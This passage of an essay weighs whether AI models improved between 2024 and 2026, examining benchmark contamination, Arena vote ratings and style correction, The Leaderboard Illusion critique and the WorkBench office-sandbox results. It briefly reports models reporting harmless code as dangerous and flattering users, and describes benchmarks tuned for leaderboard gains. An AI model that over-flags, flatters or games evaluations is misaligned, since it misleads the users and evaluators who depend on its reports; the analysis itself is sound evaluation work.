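Readers replied with evidence from private tests. The search company Kagi keeps its test questions offline and has published only a few. One asks for the capital of Finland, but tells the model to answer "Oslo" if the name begins with H. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 69% on Kagi's test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53%, compared with 44% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain those gaps. A Google DeepMind employee replied that the company had several defences against test questions getting into its training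 data, though some could slip through. Developers can also raise their benchmark scores without training on the answers. The same employee said that developers do work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, probably with some overfitting, and that benchmarks had mostly stopped predicting usefulness.

The second explanation is that benchmarks test the wrong things. Valentine argued that most of them resemble school exams, with self-contained puzzles that a model can read and solve within a few hundred tokens. A person's IQ score helps predict how they will do at other work, partly because people don't spend years training for the test. Developers do train models for tasks like those in benchmarks, so a high score is a weaker predictor of how a model will do at the rest of a job. Valentine preferred to watch Claude play Pokémon, a game in which it sometimes has to recall something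 from half an hour earlier. Other readers warned that a model's performance in the game depends heavily on the harness and on how much of the published walkthroughs it has memorized.

Someone who ran evaluations at OpenAI objected that the progress Valentine called fake was real but narrow. They found the evidence of large gains in mathematics and self-contained programming overwhelming, but accepted that the evidence for broad, loosely defined tasks was weaker. The disagreement was therefore largely over how far the narrow gains would spread. Experience in office work already differed from experience in security. A reader at a market research firm wrote that in about six months its AI tools had gone from being worth an hour's training to being able to automate around half of the firm's work, mostly by speeding people up.

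Valentine's third explanation is that developers train chatbots to please a person in conversation, and pointing out possible problems sounds cleverer than confirming that the code is fine. ZeroPath's customers wanted to hear only about flaws that an attacker could reach in software already in use. Models followed the instruction to report only those flaws some of the time, and kept reporting harmless code as dangerous.

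This habit can hide a gain in ability. Suppose a program has 10 serious flaws. An old model reports 55 possible problems, of which 5 are real, and a new one reports 99, of which 9 are real. The new model finds nearly twice as many flaws, but only one in 11 of each model's reports is real. An engineer with time to check 55 reports will find about five flaws either way.

A reader who did the same kind of work agreed with Valentine that only the Claude releases had helped. The reader's team had reduced false alarms by asking the model for an input that would trigger each flaw, then automatically checking that the input reached the faulty line. The team did not yet know whether OpenAI's reasoning models lacked the ability or needed different prompts.

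### A real stall or a local one

Several of the replies suggest checks that anyone could run before concluding that models have stalled. One is whether the test is still hard enough to show improvement. Valentine wrote that ZeroPath's benchmark had started to saturate as soon as the company switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a reader asked whether that explained the small gains afterwards. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because Valentine's developers had also noticed little change in their ability to find new flaws.

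Another check is whether the new model was tested in a harness that suits it. A harness built around one model can hold back its successor, and readers pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models needed quite different software to work well as agents. Trying a new model in the old harness is a sensible test for a business deciding whether to switch today, but it is weaker evidence of what the new model could do. ZeroPath also had not tried GPT-4.5, because it was too expensive to use in the product.

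Asking people who do different kinds of work also helps. If users in unrelated jobs still see no gain over a year or two, even with harnesses suited to the new model and tasks that the old one often failed, progress has probably stalled. Valentine partly did this by talking to other founders, but they were all building products on top of models and may have shared the same problems with instructions and harnesses.

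Later models settled much of the dispute in Valentine's own field. A reader asked whether things had changed since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Someone who appears to be Valentine replied "Completely different" and called the flaws that OpenAI's latest coding models were finding "crazy". Willison (2026) described Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as small improvements that crossed "an invisible capability line" and opened up much harder programming problems. If he is right, models could have made real progress before that point without making much difference to a company like ZeroPath.

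More evidence followed in 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 previously unknown flaws during testing (Fortune, 2026). LWN's *Firefox* records that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found by a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security company Forescout had found that 55% of models failed basic tasks in finding flaws, and that a year later every model it tested completed them. The change is large, although the two rounds did not test all the same models and the test can no longer show further improvement.

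The volunteers and companies that maintain widely used software are perhaps the best judges of AI-written bug reports, because every false report wastes their time. According to anderegg.ca (2026), the maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and curl, a tool for transferring data, had treated these reports as a nuisance. Within months the reports had become useful, and the maintainers were instead complaining that they received more than they could fix.

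Some of the gain may come from the harness, the software around the model. ZeroPath argued this in May 2026 in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (Walker, 2026). It wrote that a scanner using Mythos had found one minor flaw in curl, months after a researcher using ZeroPath and other AI scanners had prompted nearly 170 fixes. The comparison is unfair to Mythos, which searched code that others had just cleaned up, and ZeroPath sells the rival product. A guest on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever gave the opposite impression, saying that finding flaws used to take an elaborate harness but that an ordinary coding agent can now mostly do it with a one-line request.

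Even so, models can stall at one thing while they improve at others. Veracode, which sells security testing, has models write code and checks it for weaknesses. IOActive's *IOA State of AI H2 2026* (2026) cites Veracode's finding that the share of code that worked rose past 95% over two years, while the share that was secure stayed at about 55%. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives a pass rate of 15% for one common weakness in websites, hardly changed since 2025. This is much stronger evidence of a stall than Valentine had, because it comes from more than 100 models and the scores had plenty of room to rise. The stall may still partly reflect what models tend to do rather than what they are able to do, as SecurityBrief reports a separate study in which models reproduced known flaws even when they were familiar with them.

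A similar weakness affects everyday questions. AI Engineer (2026) summarizes a talk by Gostev, who tested whether models reject questions that rest on a false assumption. Newer models were not clearly better at this than older ones, except for Anthropic's latest, and more reasoning sometimes made models worse. GPT-5.4 would briefly question the assumption, then spend many paragraphs trying to answer anyway.

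## What millions of blind votes show

A home test with 20 prompts can detect only a big difference between two models, and only for one user. Arena, a public website, runs much the same blind test on requests from anyone who visits. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project from the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes on answers from 427 language models.

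### From votes to ratings

A user types a request, and the site sends it to two models picked at random. The answers appear side by side without the models' names. The user votes for one or calls a tie, and then learns which models wrote them. Arena calls each contest a battle. Willison compares the resulting scores to chess rankings, which also measure a player's strength by wins and losses.

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives each competitor a single strength, *s*, and assumes that A beats B with probability *s*_A/(*s*_A + *s*_B). A competitor three times as strong as another should win three meetings out of four. A rating is the strength on a logarithmic scale (400 log₁₀ *s*, plus a constant), so the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two ratings. If A's rating is *d* points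 above B's,

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

For a gap of 140 points, *d*/400 is 0.35 and 10⁻⁰·³⁵ is 0.447, so A should win 1/1.447 of the votes, or about 69%, ignoring ties. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so rating points are log-odds in a different unit.

A computer searches for the ratings that make the votes people cast most probable. These ratings allow comparisons even between models that were never paired in a battle. If A beats B in 60% of battles (odds of 1.5) and B beats C in 60%, multiplying the odds gives A predicted odds of 2.25 against C, or a 69% chance of winning.

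Comparisons across two years depend on such chains. OpenAI's o1 had 27,807 votes on both 27 October and 18 November 2026, so it was no longer competing when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon joined the board between those dates. Their ratings can be compared only through other models that link them, and only if voters' preferences add up along the chain as the formula assumes.

### The models of 2024 against the models of 2026

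Ratings published at different times are not comparable, because Arena recalculates every rating as votes arrive and sometimes changes its method. A copy of the scores on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives o1-preview 1,335 points in April 2025, but by November 2026 it had 1,389. These changes also make it hard to interpret Arena's published history, in which the average score of the top five models rises from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500.

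Taking both ratings from one table is safer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Arena's main table of 18 November 2026 with 1,526 points. The last column shows its expected share of the votes against four well-known models from 2024, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

| Model | Rating | Gap to Gemini 4 Carbon | Carbon's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 1,402 | 124 | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1,374 | 152 | 71% |
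| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 1,351 | 175 | 73% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1,346 | 180 | 74% |

The fairest two-year comparison is with o1, the highest-rated 2024 model still on the list, which came out 23 months before the date of the table. Allowing for chance error in the two ratings, Carbon's share is between about 66% and 69%. The true gap between the best models may be a little smaller, because the leader in early December 2024 was Gemini-Exp-1206, an experimental model no longer on the list, according to Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024).

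The gain also varies by company. OpenAI's highest-rated model has 1,485 points and would win 62% of votes against o1. Anthropic's best would win 68% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's would win 73% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, though that figure would be lower if Google's stronger experimental model were still available for comparison.

Most of the gain over o1 came in the first of the two years. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 1,486 points, 84 above o1 and 40 below Carbon. But votes may be becoming a less reliable measure of progress, because when both answers satisfy the user, the choice between them is nearly random, even if the models differ greatly on harder work.

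The ratings of Anthropic's models suggest that this is happening. Claude Fable 5.2, its leading model of late 2026, has 1,502 points on the named list of 22 November, while Claude Opus 4.6, from early in the year, has 1,503. Opus 4.6 at high reasoning effort is only 7 points above the same model without that setting, which means it would win about 51% of the votes between the two. Extra reasoning evidently makes little difference, or little that people notice, to the kinds of requests they bring to the site.

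Prices fell much more clearly. The same table lists o1 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. A DeepSeek model costs a fiftieth as much, at 30 cents and $1.20, yet it has 1,475 points and would win 60% of votes against o1. The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens each model uses, so the saving per answer could be more or less than fiftyfold. Even Carbon, at $2 and $10, costs less per token than o1.

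### Creative writing and software

Arena also ranks models on particular kinds of request. In creative writing, Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 1,525 points, 41 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of a year earlier. With that lead, Fable would win 56% of votes between the two, almost the same as on the overall board. Arena gives only ranks for the 2024 models in this category, which aren't enough to calculate win rates.

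| Rank in November 2026 | Overall | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 168 | 152 | 190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 204 | 165 | 207 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 228 | 179 | 259 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 236 | 203 | 253 |

All four old models rank higher in creative writing than overall, and lower in software. The boards cover nearly the same models, so newer models have probably improved less at stories and poems than at technical requests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months after o1, ranks 55 places above it overall at high reasoning effort but 11 places below it in creative writing. Models in the middle of the list are often only a point or two apart, so the 11-place gap could be luck, but the drop from 55 places ahead to 11 behind is harder to explain by luck. Smaller gains in creative writing would also fit Mollick's complaint that GPT-5.5's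 long fiction still had the old faults.

Arena puts 3,086,586 of its votes, a third of the total, under software and IT, whereas programming, maths and data analysis together made up only 4.6% of consumer ChatGPT requests in September 2026. The categories don't match exactly, but Arena's voters are clearly a more technical group. If the gains really are larger in software, the overall rating overstates the improvement a typical ChatGPT user would see.

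### What a win rate leaves out

A vote records which answer the user preferred, but not by how much. An answer that saves someone from a tax penalty gets the same single vote as one with a slightly better joke.

Very different improvements could therefore produce the same 67% share of votes and the same rating. The new model might be much better on 34% of requests and no different on the rest, where it would win half the votes by chance (34 + 66/2 = 67). Or it might be slightly better on every request, with many voters failing to notice. The first improvement would matter a lot to people who make those requests, while the second might matter very little to anyone.

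Counting ties also makes the difference look smaller. In a separate Arena table that leaves them out, the gap between Carbon and o1 grows to 164 points, which corresponds to Carbon winning 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Comparing the vote counts in the two tables shows that about 31% of o1's votes were ties, against 23% of Carbon's. If a quarter of the votes between the two models were ties, Carbon would win about 54 of every 100 battles and o1 would win 21.

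So a user who switched from o1 to Carbon would still prefer o1's answer about one time in five. That doesn't mean o1 is better at a fifth of tasks, because some votes for it come from luck (either model might do better on a second try) and some come from taste or carelessness.

Like a blind test at home, a win rate doesn't show whether either answer was usable. A model that fails 90% of requests can beat one that fails 95%.

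### Length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold text and lists. Sometimes they are right, because a longer answer may cover something a shorter one missed. But a developer can also gain votes by training a model to write longer, heavily formatted answers without improving the content.

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running the board, introduced a correction called style control (LMSYS, 2024). It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation, for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold passages and lists. The calculation estimates how strongly each difference sways votes and rates the models only on what those differences don't explain. Suppose two models write equally good answers, but one writes twice as much and wins 60% of the votes. If answers twice as long win 60% of the votes across the site when quality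 is equal, the correction gives the two models the same rating.

In the first corrected rankings, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked among much larger ones, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and Arena reports that it tied for first place on difficult prompts with the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT.

The correction makes a large difference to the two-year comparison. Arena still publishes an uncorrected table, so readers can compare its 27 October 2026 version with the corrected table from three weeks later. Gemini 4 Argon, another of Google's new models, appears in both.

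| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,526 | 1,522 |
| o1 | 1,366 | 1,402 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1,298 | 1,374 |
| Argon's expected share against o1 | 72% | 67% |
| Argon's expected share against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 70% |

The correction removes a quarter of Argon's lead over o1 and about a third of its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A good part of voters' preference for new models is therefore associated with longer or more heavily formatted answers.

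The corrected figures are the better guide to content, but they could be too low or too high. If a new model writes more because the extra material is useful, the correction lowers its score too much. The four terms also leave out other aspects of style, such as flattery, which could still raise a score. Arena has separately studied emotional tone, after noticing that recent models seemed more expressive than earlier ones.

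### Voters who can't check the facts

People often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer. A voter who sees two confident but conflicting replies about a medicine may not know which is right, and Arena doesn't require voters to look it up.

This makes votes a weak test of accuracy. In an invented example, an old model makes a factual error in 20% of its answers and a new one in 10%, and they are otherwise equally good. If voters caught every error, the new model would win 55% of the votes. If they caught one error in four, it would win about 51%, a lead of only 9 rating points, even though halving the error rate would be a big improvement for users.

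Direct evidence shows that votes sometimes depend on things unrelated to quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that began in March 2026, in which the site turned 10% of ordinary conversations with a single model into battles between two. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation, as it had done for style. It can do this only for biases it has found and can measure, and the voting data don't show when voters have missed a factual error.

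One remedy is to have people grade answers in their own line of work, as some later tests do.

### A changing mix of voters and requests

The chain from 2024 to 2026 is less reliable because the mix of people and questions changed over that period. The site launched a new interface on 27 May 2025, and LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from before and after the change, with an analysis of how requests had shifted.

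A larger change followed on 12 May 2026, when Arena began to count votes from the March experiment. The experiment's battles start partway through a conversation. Their prompts are longer and harder, and more often involve programming or detailed instructions. Users in these battles can skip the vote, but Arena counts only votes for one side or the other, which probably explains some of the fall in ties.

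The newest models have therefore earned more of their rating on hard technical requests than o1 did. This matters because the ranks in creative writing and software suggest that the gap between two models varies with the kind of request. A 2026 model that is especially good at programming benefits more from that strength than it would have with the requests of 2024. It is hard to say how many points this adds. Rerunning o1 on the requests of late 2026 would settle the question, but o1 is no longer in the battles.

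One advantage over a fixed benchmark is that users keep submitting new requests, which have no answer key for developers to train a model on, but developers can still train a model to please the site's voters.

### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025 Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most serious criticism of the site. They found that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions of a model in battles and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI's and Google's models had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Some of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the board, so they had an interest in the outcome.

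Part of the benefit of choosing the best of many scores is luck, but that part is fairly small. Carbon's rating comes from 4,273 votes and has a margin of error of 10 points either way, so its typical error is about 5 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with that many votes each, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average. That is equivalent to just over one percentage point of the vote, and the error shrinks as the published version collects new votes.

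If the versions really differ, the company can also choose the one that the site's voters like best. New votes won't remove the resulting gain in score, and the chosen version may or may not be more useful to anyone else. Llama 4 shows how large the gain can be. Meta announced its Maverick model with a score of 1,417, but that score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version Meta released. On the scores of April 2025, the experimental version was 82 points above o1-preview, enough to win 62% of votes against it. On the uncorrected table of October 2026, the released Maverick is 66 points below o1-preview and would win 41%.

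Singh and colleagues also tested whether data from the site helps a developer do well there. They trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that a model can learn the site's preferences, but Arena-Hard uses a model as the judge, so the gain with human voters could be much larger or smaller.

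LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It argued that a company does not treat others unfairly by submitting more models for testing, and that showing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public could not try them. The second argument is reasonable for a list meant to help people choose a model, but it doesn't resolve the statistical complaint, because readers need to know how many versions a company tested to judge how much luck or selection raised the published score.

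The site has changed some of its practices. After the Maverick episode, and before the paper appeared, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was customized. It added the released version to the board and updated its rules. It later told its critics that it was open to changing how it chooses models for battles. By November 2026, six freely downloadable models each had more than 88,000 votes, compared with about 89,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. But two of the six were Llama 3 models from before the dispute, and totals also depend on how long a model has been on the site. Arena now keeps a public record of the models it withdraws and has released the full history of its published leaderboards, which doesn't include private versions whose scores never appeared on one.

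Private testing probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI and Google were already among the most heavily tested companies when o1 came out, so o1's rating may have benefited too. Even if selection had added 40 points to Carbon's rating and nothing to o1's, Carbon would still win 62% of the votes between them.

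## A simulated office tested again after two years

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on chores in a simulated office, such as cancelling meetings and forwarding emails. It checks the finished work, whereas Arena's votes don't show whether an answer got a job done. The best agent in the 2024 paper completed 43% of the chores. When two of the researchers repeated the test in June 2026, the best agent completed 98%, though part of that gain came from changes to the test.

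### Chores in a sandbox

The office is a sandbox, a closed simulation where mistakes harm nobody. It has five databases: a calendar with 300 events, 500 emails, records of 500 visits to the company's website, records of 200 customers, and a project board with 300 tasks. An agent reads and changes them using 26 tools for actions such as searching the calendar or sending an email.

Styles and colleagues wrote 69 task templates and filled in each one ten times with different names, dates and other details, which produced 690 tasks. One of the simpler tasks is "Cancel my next meeting with yuki". In a harder one, the agent has to check whether page views fell by more than 10% in the past week. If they did, it has to book a half-hour meeting with Sam at the earliest free time tomorrow. Otherwise, it has to email Sam that traffic was stable. Some tasks take as many as 12 actions.

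A program grades each task by comparing the final databases with those that correct work would have produced. The agent can take any route and fix its own mistakes. If it tries to add a task to the "Front End" board, learns that the board is called "Front end" and tries again, it gets full credit. This method needs no rubric or model judge, but it can't grade a request that changes nothing in the databases, such as finding a recent email. WorkBench therefore leaves out one of the most common things people want from an assistant.

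In 122 of the tasks, the right outcome is to change nothing, for example because the user wants to cancel the meetings on a day that has none. An agent that did nothing would therefore have scored 18% in 2024, more than the 16% scored by Mixtral-8x7B, a freely downloadable model. GPT-4, the best of the five models, completed 75% of the tasks that needed no action, 36% of those that needed at least one, and 18% of those that needed two or more.

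### The 2026 results

In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models released between March 2023 and June 2026. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, scored highest, at 97.7%. Nine models from five companies scored above 80%.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with side effects | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.3% | 22.3% | 30.7 cents |
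| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 15.1% | 6.8 cents |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 13.0% | 5.0 cents |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 18.1% | 3.6 cents |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 61.4% | 30.4% | 6.8 cents |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | 0.3 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.0% | 3.0% | 6.7 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 2.9% | 7.6 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 35.5 cents |

The benchmark is nearly saturated. Fable 5 scored 1.5 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, a difference of about ten tasks, which is the number a single template produces.

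Both papers warn that scores in the sandbox probably overstate how well agents would do in a real office, where inboxes hold thousands of messages, including spam. In the sandbox, the agent gets each request in one message and can't ask what the user meant. Nobody has measured how many of the tasks a person would get right.

### Wrong actions

A side effect is any change to the databases that doesn't exactly match the correct outcome, such as an email to the wrong person. GPT-4 caused side effects in 26% of tasks in 2024, and Fable 5 caused them in 1.9%. For someone who lets an agent work unsupervised, this may be a bigger improvement than the rise in completed tasks, because an agent that deletes the wrong meeting creates a new problem, while one that gives up wastes a little time.

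The 26% includes some fairly harmless mistakes. GPT-4's highest rate of side effects, 54%, was on website analytics, where it often drew a chart for the wrong dates. Some of those charts may have been right, because the 2024 grader rejected correct charts whose file names gave a different end date. GPT-4o's 15.1% is a better starting point, since it comes from the same corrected test as Fable 5's figure.

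Styles and Miller conclude that capability and safety improve together on WorkBench. This is partly arithmetic, because only a failed task can count as having a side effect, so a model that completes 97.7% of tasks can't cause side effects in more than 2.3%. Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks and caused a side effect in about 13 of them, which contradicts their claim that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. GPT-4 failed far more often, but more than half of its failures changed nothing.

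In one failure from the 2026 runs, a user thought that a colleague, Dmitri, might have overdue tasks and asked the agent to book a meeting about them if he did. Dmitri had finished everything due before that day and had two tasks left that were due that day. The agent treated those two as overdue and booked the meeting.

Another task was to act if the number of engaged website users had grown by a larger percentage than the average length of a visit. Claude Opus 4.8 instead compared the percentage growth in users with the average visit length itself, and took no action. The request was worded "If it grew by more than average session duration", which is ambiguous enough that a careful colleague might have asked what it meant.

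### The falling price of GPT-4's performance

Styles and Miller report that Qwen3.5, a free-to-download model from the Chinese company Alibaba, does better than GPT-4 at about a hundredth of the cost. They give no cost for the original GPT-4, so the cost comparison seems to use GPT-4 Turbo, a later and cheaper version, which cost 30.7 cents a task, while Qwen3.5 cost 0.3 cents.

The fall in cost is smaller when measured from a later starting point. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks at 6.8 cents each, and Qwen3.5 matches that completion rate at roughly a twentieth of the cost. But Qwen3.5 caused side effects in 21.4% of tasks, compared with 15.1% for GPT-4o, so a business that has to fix those mistakes would save less than the prices suggest.

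At a fixed price of just under 7 cents a task, GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 92%. The last few percentage points are expensive. Over a thousand tasks, Fable 5 would complete about 22 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and cost about $279 more, or nearly $13 for each extra task. That could be worth paying if a failure means a missed meeting with a customer, but not for tidying a project board.

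These costs are estimates based on the length of the input and output text. Styles and Miller call them upper bounds because they don't include the discounts some companies give for sending the same instructions repeatedly. But the estimates for newer models could be too low if the logs left out hidden reasoning, which companies also charge for.

### Corrected tasks and a new harness

The gain from 43% to 97.7% is nearly 55 percentage points. Styles and Miller corrected several faulty tasks before the 2026 runs, then tested GPT-4 on both versions to measure the effect. Its score rose from 49% on the original version to 57% on the corrected one. Those eight points can't be progress in AI, because the model was the same.

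Because of some of the faults, agents failed for following instructions. In ten email tasks, the prompt showed line breaks as a backslash and the letter n, so an agent that copied the text exactly failed all ten. In another task, the user wanted to move a meeting two hours later, so that it would end at 18:30. The agent's instructions forbade meetings after 18:00, but the grader failed an agent that refused. Other tasks were practically impossible. In one, an agent had to find the person with the fewest tasks using a search that returned at most five results.

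The corrections affected roughly 90 to 95 tasks, about 14% of the total. They may have helped strong models more than GPT-4, because a faulty answer key doesn't lower the score of an agent that would have failed the task anyway. If Fable 5 did all the affected tasks properly and the old grader would have rejected every one, it would have scored only about 84% on the old version.

Faults on this scale are common, even in well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, led to corrections in 42% of the problems. Scores rose for all models, though their ranking stayed similar. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit that found faulty tests in 59.4% of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that 93 professional developers had screened before its release.

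The harness changed too. In 2024 the model had to write the word ACTION, then a tool's name and settings in a strict format, and a program extracted these from the text. GPT-4's most common error was getting this format wrong, for example by leaving out ACTION, and the program then did nothing. Letting GPT-4 retry up to five times after such an error raised its score from 43% to 49%, so the comparison of old and corrected tasks starts from 49%.

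The 2026 harness uses native tool calls, in which the model fills in a structured form for each tool and the software can prevent it from producing an invalid one. Styles and Miller credit the disappearance of format errors to both this restriction and training in tool use, so the improvement comes partly from the models and partly from the software around them.

The set-up can greatly affect a model's score. In 2024 GPT-3.5 scored 0% with all 26 tools, because the tool descriptions alone were too long for it to process at once. In 2026 a model sold under the same name, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 31.3%. The company that runs a model can also affect its score. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI analysis in which the choice of provider caused the widest swings in results. This is a particular problem for models like Qwen3.5, which any company can download and run.

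### Which old model to start from

GPT-4 itself is not among the 24 models tested in the new harness, so nobody knows exactly how much native tool calls would have helped it. The results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were tested, make the gain look smaller.

| Starting point | Tasks completed | Gain to Claude Fable 5, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as published in 2024 | 43% | 55 |
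| GPT-4, with retries | 49% | 49 |
| GPT-4, with retries, on the corrected tasks | 57% | 41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, in the new harness | 61.3% | 36 |
| GPT-4o, in the new harness | 69.0% | 29 |

The last row is the best two-year comparison. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and both did the same tasks in the same harness. The gain is little more than half of the headline figure, but it is still large, since failures fell from about 214 tasks to 16. The 43% in the headline comes from GPT-4, which first appeared in March 2023, more than three years before Fable 5.

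However, the rerun included only three models from before 2025, all made by OpenAI, so GPT-4o may not have been the best agent of 2024. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 would have scored above 69%, the best score has risen by less than 29 points since late 2024.

A newer model isn't always better, even from the same company. GPT-5.1 came out about 18 months after GPT-4o but scored nine points lower, and it scored 24 points lower than GPT-5, which was only three months older. The cause may be a setting rather than a loss of ability. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning unless a developer asks for it, while GPT-5 reasons by default, and Styles and Miller don't report which setting they used. Mistral Medium 3.5, a newer model than GPT-4o from the French company Mistral, cost as much per task as GPT-4o but completed fewer tasks and caused twice as many side effects.

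### Had the newer models seen the answers?

The tasks and their answer key have been public on GitHub, a code-sharing site, since 2024. The newer models' training data could have included them, but GPT-4's and GPT-4o's could not, because OpenAI trained both models before the benchmark came out.

Contamination can help a model in two ways. The model might skip the search because it remembers a particular answer, for example that cancelling the next meeting with Nadia means deleting event 00000035. Or it might learn habits that suit this benchmark, such as searching again whenever exactly five results come back. These habits would also help with tasks the model had never seen, as long as they came from the same templates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found this effect elsewhere. Training a model on near-copies of some questions in a benchmark also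 improved its answers to other questions in the same benchmark.

Developers usually filter test questions out of training data by searching for matching strings of words, which misses reworded copies. The same study found that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contained questions with the same meaning as 78% of the problems in one set of programming puzzles.

Styles and Miller kept none of the tasks private, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from better ability and how much from memory, and they call their trend an upper bound on real progress. That bound applies only to these tasks, and with scores this close to 100%, WorkBench scores wouldn't reflect any improvement on harder office work.

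### How much contamination could add

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured the effect on two other public benchmarks, one of school arithmetic and one of multiple-choice science questions. They took 200 questions from each benchmark and reworded each question in two ways, keeping its facts and answer. A model that does better on the public wording may have seen it before. Rewording can also accidentally make a question slightly harder, so they ran the same comparison on questions that had never been public.

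Tests of five open models showed no sign of an advantage from exposure in any of them, but the results were quite uncertain. The tests ruled out an advantage of more than about five points in four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. In others, the advantage could have been as large as 21 points.

They then checked whether the method could detect a leak they had planted by training four models on the public wording of 100 arithmetic questions. Accuracy on that wording rose by 25 points compared with questions they hadn't leaked. But it also rose by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, because a model that has learned a question can often recognize it in other words. Comparing the two versions would therefore reveal only 6 points of the inflation and miss about three-quarters of it, with an uncertainty range from half to all of it.

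So getting the same scores on reworded WorkBench tasks would not show that the models were free of contamination. A better test needs new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used new arithmetic problems written to match a public set. According to Opoku and Banahene, accuracy fell by up to 8% for some families of models and hardly at all for others. *MathArena* (2025) compared a 2024 school mathematics competition with the 2025 one, and many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the older one than expected. Even new questions may not be entirely new, since eight of the 2025 problems closely resembled problems found online.

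The evidence closest to office work points the other way. *ORQA* (2026) tests professional knowledge, and 14 of its 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources newer than their training data as on questions from older sources. The newest models had few questions from newer sources, and GPT-5.4 had only three.

If contamination had added 25 points to Fable 5's score on WorkBench, its real score would be about 73%, only four points above GPT-4o's. An effect that large is unlikely, because Opoku and Banahene trained their models directly on the leaked questions, while WorkBench would be a tiny part of the text a developer collects from the web. Access to the answers also didn't guarantee a good score, since Mistral Small 4, from 2026, completed only 38.3% of the tasks. Contamination could still account for several of the 29 points.

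### Keeping some tasks private

Styles and Miller suggest keeping some tasks private in the next version. Those tasks should come from new templates, because a model that has practised on the public tasks would have an advantage on new ones made from the same templates. The public and private tasks should also be equally hard to begin with. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with public and private questions, checked this by running 47 model set-ups on both halves and found nearly the same ranking. If models later score higher on the public half than on the private half, contamination is a likely explanation.

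Private tasks can stop being private when researchers test a commercial model, because they have to send every question to the company that runs it, which may keep a record and later train on it. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that school exams have less of this problem, since students remember only a little of what they read. Researchers can avoid sending questions to the company by running models like Qwen3.5 on their own computers, but they can't do this with Claude or GPT models.

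Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to trust. Outsiders could easily inspect WorkBench because everything was public. They could not have noticed the faulty email tasks if the set had been private. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test measures, how it is scored and the evidence that it works. For WorkBench, that could mean publishing the sandbox, the tools and a few sample tasks, and letting an independent auditor check the hidden answer key.

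## Four generations of one company's models on business cases

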